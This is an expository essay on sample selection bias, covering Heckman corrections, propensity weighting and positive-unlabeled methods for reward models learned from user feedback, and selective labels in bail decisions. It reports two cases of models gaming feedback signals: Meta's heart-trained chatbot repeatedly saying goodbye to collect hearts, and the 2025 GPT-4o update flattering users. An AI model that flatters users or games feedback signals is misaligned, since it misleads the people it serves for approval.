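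Selection distorts some estimates more than others. If $\lambda$ is unrelated to $x$, leaving it out biases only the intercept. Similarly, the effect of fever stayed intact when recording rates depended only on the doctor's choice. If a feature affects recording but not the outcome, leaving $\lambda$ out can make that feature look like a cause of the outcome. In Heckman's example, having children may appear to change working women's wages when it affects only whether women work.

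### Ratings from people who feel strongly

In the app example, suppose that users' satisfaction averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and that its correlation with willingness to leave a score is 0.5, so that $c$ is 1. If half the users respond, the average score is 5.80. If a tenth respond, it is 6.75. Two models that users like equally would then appear almost a point apart because one has a less conspicuous rating button.

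This version assumes that satisfied users respond, but often both delighted and angry users do, which breaks the single-threshold rule. Let $v$ now be how strongly a user feels, from very negative to very positive, with the same covariance of 1 with satisfaction. If the top tenth and the bottom tenth leave scores, the errors cancel and the average is correct, although the scores are far more spread out than users' opinions. If the top tenth and the bottom fifth respond, the average score is about 4.65, which is slightly too low. A learner that applies Heckman's formula to this 30% response rate, even with the right covariance, subtracts another 1.16 and arrives at about 3.5, making the error more than four times as large.

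The response rate alone doesn't show which rule people follow. Many very high and very low scores would suggest the two-sided rule, but they could also mean users really are divided. Kim and Lee (2025) explain in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable* that corrections of this kind require the bias to depend only on the propensity, but that two groups with the same propensity can have quite different biases when people enter the data for opposite reasons.

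### What an exclusion restriction adds

An *exclusion restriction* is an assumption that a variable affects one part of the process and not another. Here it means something in $z$ affects whether a value gets recorded but has no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the app shows a large pop-up to a random half of its users and a small link to the rest. The pop-up gets a 50% response rate and an average score of 5.80, and the link gets 10% and 6.75. Because the split is random, the two groups are equally satisfied, so the difference of 0.95 in average score must come from who responded. The two values of $\lambda$ also differ by 0.95, so $c$ is 1, and the true average is $5.80 - 0.80 = 5$.

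The pop-up must not make people like the answers less by irritating them, and it must not change how strongly responding is related to satisfaction. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) states the second condition explicitly and notes that, without it, the usual exclusion restriction does not determine the answer.

Even with a perfect experiment, the estimate still depends partly on assuming a normal curve, because no group responded in full. If the learner instead assumes that expected satisfaction rises linearly with a user's rank in willingness to respond, the same two averages imply a true mean of about 4.6. The random pop-up has shown that selection is present and in which direction, but the learner still has to extrapolate from a 50% response rate to 100%. If a third group had been paid enough that nearly everyone responded, $\lambda$ would be close to zero for that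 group and the shape of the curve would hardly matter. Econometricians call this identification at infinity.

Without an exclusion restriction, the same features predict both the outcome and recording. $\lambda$ is then a curved function of variables already in the regression, and the learner can separate the selection effect from the effects of those variables only through that curvature. The curvature is slight and comes from the assumption of normal errors. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ falls from 0.80 to 0.29 but stays within about 0.03 of a straight line.

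Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases over roughly this range, with a true slope of 1. With an exclusion restriction, the estimated slope was 0.73 with a standard error of 0.16. Without one, it was 1.40 with a standard error of 0.45. When they widened the explanatory variable's range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-5, 5]$, still without an exclusion restriction, the standard error fell to 0.05. At the upper end of the wider range, nearly every case is recorded, so there is little selection to correct.

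### How well the correction works

Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, surveyed studies that tested the estimator on simulated data. The estimator gave reasonable results when $\lambda$ was not too closely related to the other variables. When it was, an ordinary regression on the recorded cases, with no correction, was the most robust of the simple methods. The uncorrected estimate is biased, but the corrected one can vary so much from sample to sample that it is usually further from the truth.

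Those results concern precision, but the correction can fail in other ways when the errors are not normal. Toomet and Henningsen ran another simulation with strongly lopsided errors, in which the learner sees only one of two outcomes for each case. With an exclusion restriction, the slopes came out near their true value of 1, but most of the intercepts were clearly wrong. Without one, the fitting procedure usually failed to reach an answer. In a run where it did, it estimated one of the slopes at 0.35, while ordinary regression gave 0.37, so the correction made almost no difference. These are single simulated datasets chosen to illustrate a failure, and they don't show how often real data are this bad.

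Bushway and colleagues reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that applied the method. Of these, 21 had no exclusion restriction, and many put the predicted probability into the regression in place of $\lambda$. When the correction changed their results only slightly, some authors took this as a sign that selection was not a problem. Bushway and colleagues reply that the correction may have failed to detect it.

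They then tried the method on 148,890 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, just over half of which ended in imprisonment. In the uncorrected regression, men's sentences were 0.37 months longer than women's. The correction raised this to 2.33 months. They did not think the corrected figure was more reliable than the uncorrected one, because they had no exclusion restriction. Maximum likelihood produced no estimate. They preferred to calculate how large the bias could be for each possible correlation between the two errors, which put the difference between 0.37 and 3.35 months.

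The method's defenders attribute its problems to different causes. Leung and Yu, whose work Bushway and colleagues discuss, argue that the correction can be used without an exclusion restriction if the condition number, a standard measure of overlap among the explanatory variables, is below 20. In the Pennsylvania data it was 19.66. But Leung and Yu's simulations used normal errors, so they don't show whether the correction works when errors aren't normal. Bastos, Barreto-Souza and Genton (2020), in *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters*, re-examined a survey of medical spending that critics often use against the model. They argue that the problem may be the assumption that selection is equally strong for everyone, and they let its strength vary with people's recorded features. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t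 Models* (2014) keeps Heckman's structure but replaces the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values.

Kim and Lee need neither a normal distribution nor an exclusion restriction. Suppose 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds are equally likely to leave a score, while people in between rarely do. If the bias depends only on the propensity to leave a score, it is the same for both groups, so any difference between their average scores reflects age. The learner can check for such patterns because it can estimate propensities from a censored sample. It also has to assume that satisfaction follows a simpler pattern than responding does, such as a straight line in age. The method recovers only differences in satisfaction, because the overall level can't be separated from the selection bias. A company could therefore learn which users like its model more, but not whether users like it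 on the whole.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a case where researchers could look up the missing answers. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey of working conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic that offered people randomly chosen payments for taking part, which provided an exclusion restriction by design. They linked the survey to administrative records on both respondents and nonrespondents, and found large bias from nonresponse. Of the methods they tried, a model with two unobserved traits governing participation, where Heckman's has one, came closest to the truth. Random incentives therefore look worth paying for, though the model of who responds still matters.

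### When the quantity sought is a reward

In *Estimating Selection Models*, Adams presents Heckman's work as an extension of revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people value from what they choose. A woman who takes a job reveals that she values the wage more than whatever she would otherwise do with her time. But Heckman also had data on wages and hours, both in known units, which a learner that sees only choices lacks.

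Suppose an annotator prefers the first of two answers when $d + e > 0$, where $d$ is the difference in reward, and the comparison enters the record only when $t + v > 0$. Reward models trained on clicks have much the same problem. Bushway and colleagues point out that Heckman's two-step method has no simple counterpart for discrete choices, so we can't just calculate $\lambda$ and add it to the softmax rule. Several of the criminologists did something similar with yes-or-no outcomes.

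The reason is that selection changes the spread of $e$ as well as its average. In a wage regression, a smaller spread affects the standard errors and leaves the formula for the mean alone. In a choice model, the spread of the noise sets the units in which the learner measures reward. If $e$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with $v$, and half the comparisons reach the record, the standard deviation among those falls to about 0.77. A learner that corrects the average but not the spread overstates differences in reward by about 30%. The proper calculation treats the two events together:

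$$P(\text{first preferred and recorded}) = \Phi_2(d,t;\rho),$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the cumulative probability of two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. This is the bivariate probit model. It depends on the assumed shape of the errors just as Heckman's does, and in one policing study that Bushway and colleagues describe, it failed to produce an answer because the researchers had no exclusion restriction.

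We also can't check the result as Dutz and colleagues did. Tax records include the income of people who ignore a survey, but no register holds the reward that an annotator attached to an answer. The learner can test whether its model predicts further choices, including those of people who had to be paid to respond. This test is weaker because different rewards can predict the same choices.

When the people choosing have private information, the choice can itself be the selection rule. If the blood-pressure clinic recorded how much each patient benefited, patients on A would show an average benefit of 10 and patients on B an average of 1. A would look better by 9, although over all patients it is better by only 1.75. The data lack the benefit each patient would have had from the other drug because the doctors chose well. Economists handle this with a switching model, which gives each treatment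 its own outcome equation and correction term. Toomet and Henningsen describe it as suited to people who use private information about the outcomes to pick the better of two options. The usual version, which assumes normal distributions, would fit this clinic badly because the benefits are so lopsided. Even a version that fitted well would estimate how much patients benefit, which is the doctors' reward function only if the doctors cared about nothing else.

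## Feedback that users choose to give

Paid annotators judge every answer a developer assigns them, but most chatbot users read an answer and move on. Only a few rate it, copy it or write back with thanks. Developers would like to learn from these reactions because they cost almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But users decide whether to react, so the record has the same selection problem as the wages in Heckman's model. Copies and clicks make the problem harder because they record only approval.

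### From reactions to labels

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They then trained the chatbot on this score and on scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgements. Developers can also build labels from what the user does next. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tests several such labels, including whether the user replies, how long the reply is and whether its tone is positive.

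In a live test of Meta's method with at least a million prompts per version, users gave hearts 9.7% more often when hearts had a small weight in training, and 28% more often when they had a larger one. But people often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the larger weight used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Some of the extra hearts may have come because the model created more moments when people tend to respond, not because its answers improved.

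The zeros are the less informative labels, because a message without a heart may have annoyed the user, left them indifferent, or pleased them without prompting a long press. People's opinions also affect whether they respond. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service, in which 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. When the researchers asked the same users to rate ten randomly chosen songs, four and five stars were far less common than in the ratings users had entered on their own. Part of that difference comes from what users heard, since the service let them steer their station towards music they liked.

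Treating silence as dislike can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational ones, and users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

| | Users who like the answer | Users who respond | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 50% | 40% | 200 | 200 |
| Conversational | 80% | 5% | 40 | 10 |

A learner that counts silence as dislike estimates that users like 20% of the factual answers and 4% of the conversational ones. Dropping the silent users gives the right figure for each type, but the overall figure comes out at 53% (240 of 450) instead of the true 65%, because most of the responses are about factual answers.

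### Weighting responses by how likely they were

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the overall figure by counting each response as several. If one user in 20 responds to conversational answers, each response stands for 20 users. Let $y$ be 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not, let $T$ be 1 if the user responds, and let $e(x)$ be the propensity to respond to an answer with text $x$. The learner averages $Ty/e(x)$ over all answers, counting silent cases as zero. If responding does not depend on liking once the text is fixed, then

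$$E\left[\frac{Ty}{e(x)}\,\middle|\,x\right] = \frac{P(T=1|x)\,P(y=1|x)}{e(x)} = P(y=1|x).$$

In the example, the 200 factual thumbs-up count as $200/0.4 = 500$ and the 40 conversational ones as $40/0.05 = 800$. Together they make 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%. The same weights can be used in a training loss, so a reward model can learn as if everyone had responded. The weights also add noise, because a single extra thumbs-up on a conversational answer adds 20 to the estimated number of satisfied users.

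The condition on responding is Rubin's "missing at random", and the radio survey suggests that it often fails. If 20% of the readers who like an answer respond and 5% of the others do, an even split of opinion looks like 80% approval. Departures from protocol likewise looked too common when doctors explained them more often. Weights that depend only on the text leave the 80% unchanged, because they multiply thumbs-up and thumbs-down by the same number and so can't correct for differences between people who read the same text.

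In *CausalRM* (March 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues apply propensity weights to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. Their method also allows for mistaken feedback by modelling how errors arise. For example, if one rating in ten is a slip, an answer that 80% of raters like gets 74% approval, and a learner given the error rate can recover the 80%. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how a model handles harmful requests. They describe the selection problem as users responding mainly to answers they feel strongly about. Weighting by each answer's propensity corrects for this to the extent that the text determines how strongly users feel, but not when readers of the same text disagree and respond at different rates.

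Copies need a different calculation, because a user who dislikes an answer has no way to say so by copying. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) defines the propensity for such data, $e$, as the chance that a liked answer gets a recorded response. Each copy stands for $1/e$ liked answers, of which $1/e - 1$ are hidden among the silent cases. The learner counts every silent case as disliked, then subtracts the hidden likes. If the 40 conversational thumbs-up were copies, with $e = 0.05$, they would stand for 800 liked answers, 760 of them silent. That leaves 200 of the 960 silent cases as disliked, which is the correct number.

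In a training loss, let $\delta_1$ be the cost of the model's prediction if the user likes the answer and $\delta_0$ the cost if not. A copied answer contributes $\delta_1/e + (1-1/e)\delta_0$ and a silent one contributes $\delta_0$. For a liked answer, the expected contribution is

$$e\left[\frac{\delta_1}{e} + \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)\delta_0\right] + (1-e)\,\delta_0 = \delta_1,$$

as it should be, and a disliked answer always contributes $\delta_0$. This loss is unbiased if the propensities are right. If the learner believed that 4% of satisfied users copy conversational answers when 5% do, it would conclude that everyone likes them.

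### ImplicitRM's four groups

A company that records only copies doesn't know these propensities, since it can't count the satisfied users who stayed silent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose ImplicitRM, which estimates liking and responding together. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks take this list as input. One estimates $f$, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates $t$, the probability that the user is disposed to respond. A copy occurs only if both are true, so there are four groups of cases, three of which look the same in the record. For two pairs of estimates, the silent cases divide as follows:

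| Group | Record | Share of silent cases if $f=0.8$, $t=0.25$ | Share if $f=0.4$, $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, responds | Copy | 0% | 0% |
| Likes it, does not respond | Nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Dislikes it, disposed to respond | Nothing | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| Dislikes it, not disposed to respond | Nothing | 18.75% | 37.5% |

The shares come from Bayes' rule. For silent users who like the answer, for instance, the share is $f(1-t)/(1-ft)$. Call this $w$ for a silent case, and set $w=1$ for a copy. ImplicitRM trains the liking network to minimise

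$$-\left[w\log f + (1-w)\log(1-f)\right],$$

averaged over all cases, leaving out a small constant that the researchers add to the shares. A silent case therefore counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. The responding network has a matching loss. At each step, the learner calculates the shares from the current networks, holds them fixed while it adjusts both networks, then calculates them again. The liking network becomes the reward model.

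Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with ratings for every answer. They reduced the ratings to liked or disliked, hid most of the information to imitate copying, and measured how well each method predicted the original labels on untouched test data. They report $R^2$, the share of variation in the labels that a model accounts for. The naive method treats a lack of feedback as dislike.

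| Dataset | Naive | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of ImplicitRM's improvement over naive training comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid that mistake. SelectMix, a competing method for noisy labels, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over naive training also depends on how many satisfied users respond. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when a tenth of them responded and 0.10 when nine tenths did.

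The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small language models, and had a third model judge whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. The scores are the share judged safe:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, naive | Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | Qwen3 4B, naive | Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.838 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| StrongReject | 0.901 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.987 |
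| WildGuardMix | 0.765 | 0.883 | 0.809 | 0.897 |

ImplicitRM beat the best competing method by 2 to 4 percentage points. A model that refused every request would score 1 on these tests, so they don't measure helpfulness. The "liked" label in this experiment came from ratings of how severe an answer's potential harm was, so the method recovered safety judgements that the researchers had hidden. When real users copy an answer, they may not be judging its safety. Han and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Meta's data, where users seldom gave hearts to refusals. The reward model therefore sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

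### What a copy rate cannot show

The record gives only the copy rate for each answer. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that, in general, the chance of a recorded positive is the chance of being positive times the propensity, which is the chance that a positive is recorded. The copy rate is 20% if 80% of users like an answer and a quarter of those copy it, but it is also 20% if 40% like it and half of those copy it. More data of this kind would not show which is true.

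ImplicitRM's training has the same problem. Suppose the networks estimate 0.8 for liking and 0.25 for responding. Copies count fully as liked and silent cases count as 75% liked, so the average is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, and the liking estimate does not change. If the networks start from 0.4 and 0.5, the average is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, and the estimate again does not change. The two networks have the same design, receive the same input, and have losses that mirror each other. Swapping them would fit the copies equally well, so nothing in the objective determines which network measures liking.

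Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, but their theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. A learner that had the true probabilities could average them over copied and silent cases, as in the sums above, and get the true share of users who like the answer. The theorem therefore assumes knowledge of the quantity that the reward model is supposed to estimate. In 2018, Bekker and colleagues showed that a loss of the same form is biased, even with correct propensities, when the group probabilities come from the model's own predictions, and that a model that predicts "liked" for everything gets a perfect loss of zero. ImplicitRM holds the probabilities fixed during each update, which removes the direct incentive to predict "liked" for everything but does not rule out that training settles there.

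ImplicitRM also assumes that liking and responding are independent once the text is fixed, but the simulated users in the experiments responded with probability 1 if they liked the answer and 0.5 if they didn't. This mismatch doesn't affect the data, because users who dislike an answer never copy it, whether or not they respond. The learner can therefore treat $t$ as the response rate among people who like the answer.

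A more serious limitation is that the researchers then hid liked answers at random until a chosen proportion remained visible, according to their appendix. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of being copied, whatever its text. The older methods assume this uniform rate, but Wang and colleagues say real feedback violates the assumption, since people copy facts into documents but rarely copy small talk. When the rate is uniform, copy rates are proportional to liking, so even naive training should in principle rank the answers correctly. The benchmark therefore does not test the kind of selection that reversed the ranking in the thumbs-up example.

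Separating the two factors requires a further assumption. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the parameters are identifiable if liking and propensity both follow logistic curves with different parameters. The learner still needs a reason to decide which curve represents liking, because the product of the two is the same in either order. Like Heckman's model without an exclusion restriction, this approach relies on an assumed functional form.

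An assumption about the product is easier to defend. Suppose copying is easy on a computer and awkward on a phone, and the device doesn't affect whether people like an answer. If users on computers copy answer A 20% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, A is liked twice as often as B. If B appeared only on phones, the learner could still compare them through a third answer that appeared on both devices. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule for search results, where users click a result only if they notice it and find it relevant. The paper treats display conditions as a network, with a link between two conditions when the same content appeared under both. The clicks determine relative relevance if and only if the network is connected. If it isn't, a company can add a missing link by showing some content under a second condition.

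This gives relative liking, which is enough to rank answers. Finding the absolute level also requires, for example, a kind of answer that everyone is known to like, or a random sample of users who all agree to give a rating. Bekker and colleagues estimated the two factors together by assuming that propensity depends on a few known features. On eight datasets that they had built to satisfy this assumption, their method usually beat methods that assume a constant propensity. *PUe* (2026) warns that their method can assign a propensity near 1 to recorded cases and near 0 to unrecorded ones. The weight $1/e$ is then close to 1 for every recorded case, so it corrects almost nothing.

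### Using what happened next

When users can record both likes and dislikes, later events can help fill in the missing ratings. A *shadow variable* is a recorded variable that is related to the missing value but, among cases with the same value, unrelated to whether that value was recorded. Heckman's exclusion restriction instead uses a variable that affects whether the outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself.

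*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the next state as the shadow variable. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made in one way to estimate how well another way of making them would work, which spares patients a risky trial. In the paper's example, patients with a chronic illness may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire when they feel worse, but the hospital still records their next laboratory results.

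A small version shows the calculation. Of 1,000 patients on the same treatment, 500 feel well (a reward of 1) and 500 feel unwell (0). The questionnaire comes back from 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, so 75% of the respondents feel well. Suppose the next blood test is normal for 80% of patients who feel well and 30% of those who don't. The learner can estimate both percentages from the respondents alone, because answering the questionnaire has no further connection with the test. It then looks for a number to assign to each test result so that the average comes out at the true reward in both groups:

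$$0.8\,b_{\text{normal}} + 0.2\,b_{\text{abnormal}} = 1, \qquad 0.3\,b_{\text{normal}} + 0.7\,b_{\text{abnormal}} = 0.$$

The solution is 1.4 for a normal result and −0.6 for an abnormal one. Among the 400 patients with no questionnaire, 145 have normal results and 255 abnormal ones, so their rewards add up to $145 \times 1.4 - 255 \times 0.6 = 50$. Adding the 450 respondents who feel well gives 500 out of 1,000, which is correct. The learner did not have to model who skips the questionnaire. The function $b$, which Wei and colleagues call a bridge function, gives correct average rewards but cannot be used for a single patient, since nobody's reward is 1.4.

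The bridge is unreliable when the next state is only weakly related to the reward. If 55% of patients who feel well and 45% of the others had normal results, the two bridge values would be 5.5 and −4.5, and small errors in the percentages would cause large errors in the answer. The method also fails if something unrecorded affects both the questionnaire and the next test, such as a relative who reminds the patient to fill in forms and take medicine. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hidden influences on recording could bias their results. Their approach still requires less than *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), which needs a separate shadow variable and a correct model of why patients drop out.

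In simulations with 20% to 80% of rewards missing, the bridge method had the smallest error of the five methods compared. It also had the least bias on data from 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, where rewards were hidden artificially so that the right answer was known. This second test was easy because the reward was the fall in an organ-failure score from one period to the next. The recorded state included that score, so the missing reward could almost be calculated from the next state. Answers to a quality-of-life questionnaire would be much harder to reconstruct from blood tests.

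A chatbot's developer might use the next message in the same way. If satisfied users tend to write "thanks" and dissatisfied ones tend to rephrase the question, the messages of people who left a rating could help the developer estimate the opinions of people who didn't. This assumes that equally satisfied users write the same next message whether or not they stopped to rate, which is doubtful if some of them close the app. The method can't work for copies, because the learner needs some recorded cases of dislike to find out what dissatisfied users do next, and copies provide none.

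### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's own account attributes the model's sycophancy to thumbs-up data only with qualifications.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, adds that the update introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that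 the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

The account also leaves out whether the users who left ratings differed from those who didn't. If users who were satisfied with flattering answers were especially likely to press thumbs-up, better estimates of each user's likelihood of leaving a rating would have reduced the problem. But if most users simply preferred flattery in the moment, even a perfect correction for missing ratings would have reproduced that preference. The trial before release could not show which was the case, because it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users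 liked the new model by those measures. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded positively.

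## Why the same choices fit different goals and different information

A rating, like any other choice, depends on both what a person wants and what they think is true. If every ChatGPT user had rated every answer, OpenAI would have known how many approved of flattery, but not whether they enjoyed being flattered or believed the praise was accurate.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, sets out the problem for economics. Economists usually assume that a person who is unsure of some fact $u$ gives each possibility a probability $q(u)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected reward:

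$$\sum_u q(u)\,r(a,u).$$

The record contains the action but not the beliefs $q$ or the rewards $r$, and many combinations of the two lead to the same action. A learner can assume particular beliefs and work out which rewards would explain the action, but it would have inferred different rewards if it had assumed different beliefs.

### Beliefs and rewards enter as a product

Suppose we halve the probability that a person gives to some situation and double every reward in that situation. The products of probability and reward stay the same. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them multiplies every action's total by the same number, so the best action does not change. If there are no limits on how rewards can depend on the situation, we cannot distinguish the two descriptions, however many choices we observe.

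Restricting the rewards helps only to a limited extent. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a model to the decisions of language models in which a change in beliefs can only approximately offset a change in utilities. Even so, at realistic sample sizes, the choices determine expected utility quite precisely but provide little information about the beliefs and utilities behind it. This problem adds to the reward ambiguity that remains even when the learner knows everything the demonstrator knew. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* maps that ambiguity in detail, and Cao and colleagues reduced it in 2021 by combining several environments.

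Manski illustrates the difficulty with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers proposers with two possible goals and three possible beliefs. A selfish proposer maximises their own expected payoff, and a fair one maximises the expected product of the two payoffs. With \$100 to divide, they make these offers:

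| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% at \$50 | \$25 | \$50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% at \$50 | \$50 | \$50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% at \$100 | \$50 | \$67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. Two of those four are selfish, and they offer half because they expect the other player to reject anything less.

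Economists commonly deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, argues that this assumption is hard to believe for beliefs about something like the financial return to a degree. A teenager estimating that return faces the same problem as labour economists, who still disagree about how to do it after perhaps hundreds of studies.

A wrong assumption about what people knew can also make them look indifferent to something they care about. Suppose a degree pays much more for abler students, but teenagers don't know this and all expect the average return. If their taste for studying is unrelated to ability, able teenagers will be no more likely to enrol than others. An economist who assumes that they know how returns vary may then conclude that teenagers don't care about money. The economist wrongly assumes the teenagers had information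 they lacked, whereas in the clinic example the doctors knew more than the record showed.

### The clinic with a less reliable reading

The doctors at the clinic gave A to a quarter of their patients. Let $k$ be the ratio of the stakes: what A is worth to a patient with low blood pressure, divided by what B is worth to a patient with high blood pressure. In the original example it was 10. A doctor who thinks that a patient has low pressure with probability $p$ expects $pk$ from A and $1-p$ from B, in units of B's value, and so prescribes A when

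$$k > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the doctors know each patient's pressure exactly, $p$ is always 1 or 0 and, as before, any positive value of $k$ fits.

Now suppose the doctors have only a rough signal, which reads "low" for 25% of patients and is correct for 60% of those. Out of 1,000 patients, 250 have low pressure, and the signal reads "low" for 150 of them. The other 100 are among the 750 patients with a "high" reading, so each of those 750 still has a 13% chance of low pressure. If the doctors follow the signal, A again goes to a quarter of the patients, but this time only some stakes are consistent with their choices. Prescribing A after a "low" reading makes sense only if $k$ is at least $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67. Prescribing B after a "high" reading makes sense only if $k$ is at most $0.867/0.133$, or 6.5. The original stakes of 10 to 1 no longer fit, because with those stakes a 13% chance of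 low pressure would be enough reason to prescribe A, and the doctors would give it to everyone.

The same calculation works for signals of other qualities, as long as they read "low" for a quarter of patients:

| Share of "low" readings that are right | Chance of low pressure after a "high" reading | Values of $k$ that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Any positive value |
| 90% | 3% | 0.11 to 29 |
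| 60% | 13% | 0.67 to 6.5 |
| 25% (no information) | 25% | Exactly 3 |

In the last row, the doctors are indifferent between the drugs and happen to choose A a quarter of the time. The learner has the same data in every row, so what it can conclude about the doctors' goals depends on what it assumes they knew. The better informed it assumes they were, the less it learns about the stakes.

The doctors act on how accurate they think the signal is, so knowing its true accuracy would not be enough to determine the stakes. If "low" readings are right 60% of the time but the doctors believe the figure is 90%, the stakes could be anywhere between 0.11 and 29.

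Data on outcomes can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a laboratory later determined what each patient's pressure had been at the time of the prescription, and found that it was low for 60% of the patients on A and 13% of those on B. If the doctors' beliefs were right on average, $k$ must lie between 0.67 and 6.5, whatever information they used. Each doctor who prescribed A thought low pressure was likely enough to justify it, so the average chance of low pressure among patients on A must also be high enough. The same reasoning applies to B. But the learner needs the laboratory results for both groups, and in many settings the decision prevents one group's outcome from occurring.

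### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court. If the judge releases the defendant, the record will show whether the prediction was right. A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody finds out whether they would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a form of the selection problem that Heckman studied in wages. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who used it in 2017 for outcomes that are a consequence of the decisions under study.

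One way to fill the gap is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* that this fails if judges also respond to things the database lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The other methods all rely on assumptions that no one can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

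Judges seem to use unrecorded information. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated all the simple decision trees that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one, then identified the rulings that every tree got wrong. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate mentioned that was not in the database. This is good evidence that the record is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the missing details caused the rulings, since hearings in the other cases probably contain such details too.

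The magistrates also differed from one another. Similar cases received the same ruling about 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The magistrates may have had different priorities or read the same facts differently, and we cannot tell which from the rulings alone.

### When a judge's decisions rule something out

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out exactly when such data can show that a judge is making mistakes. The analysis allows the judge to have any private information and tests whether any combination of information and goals could make the decisions sensible, given beliefs that are accurate on average.

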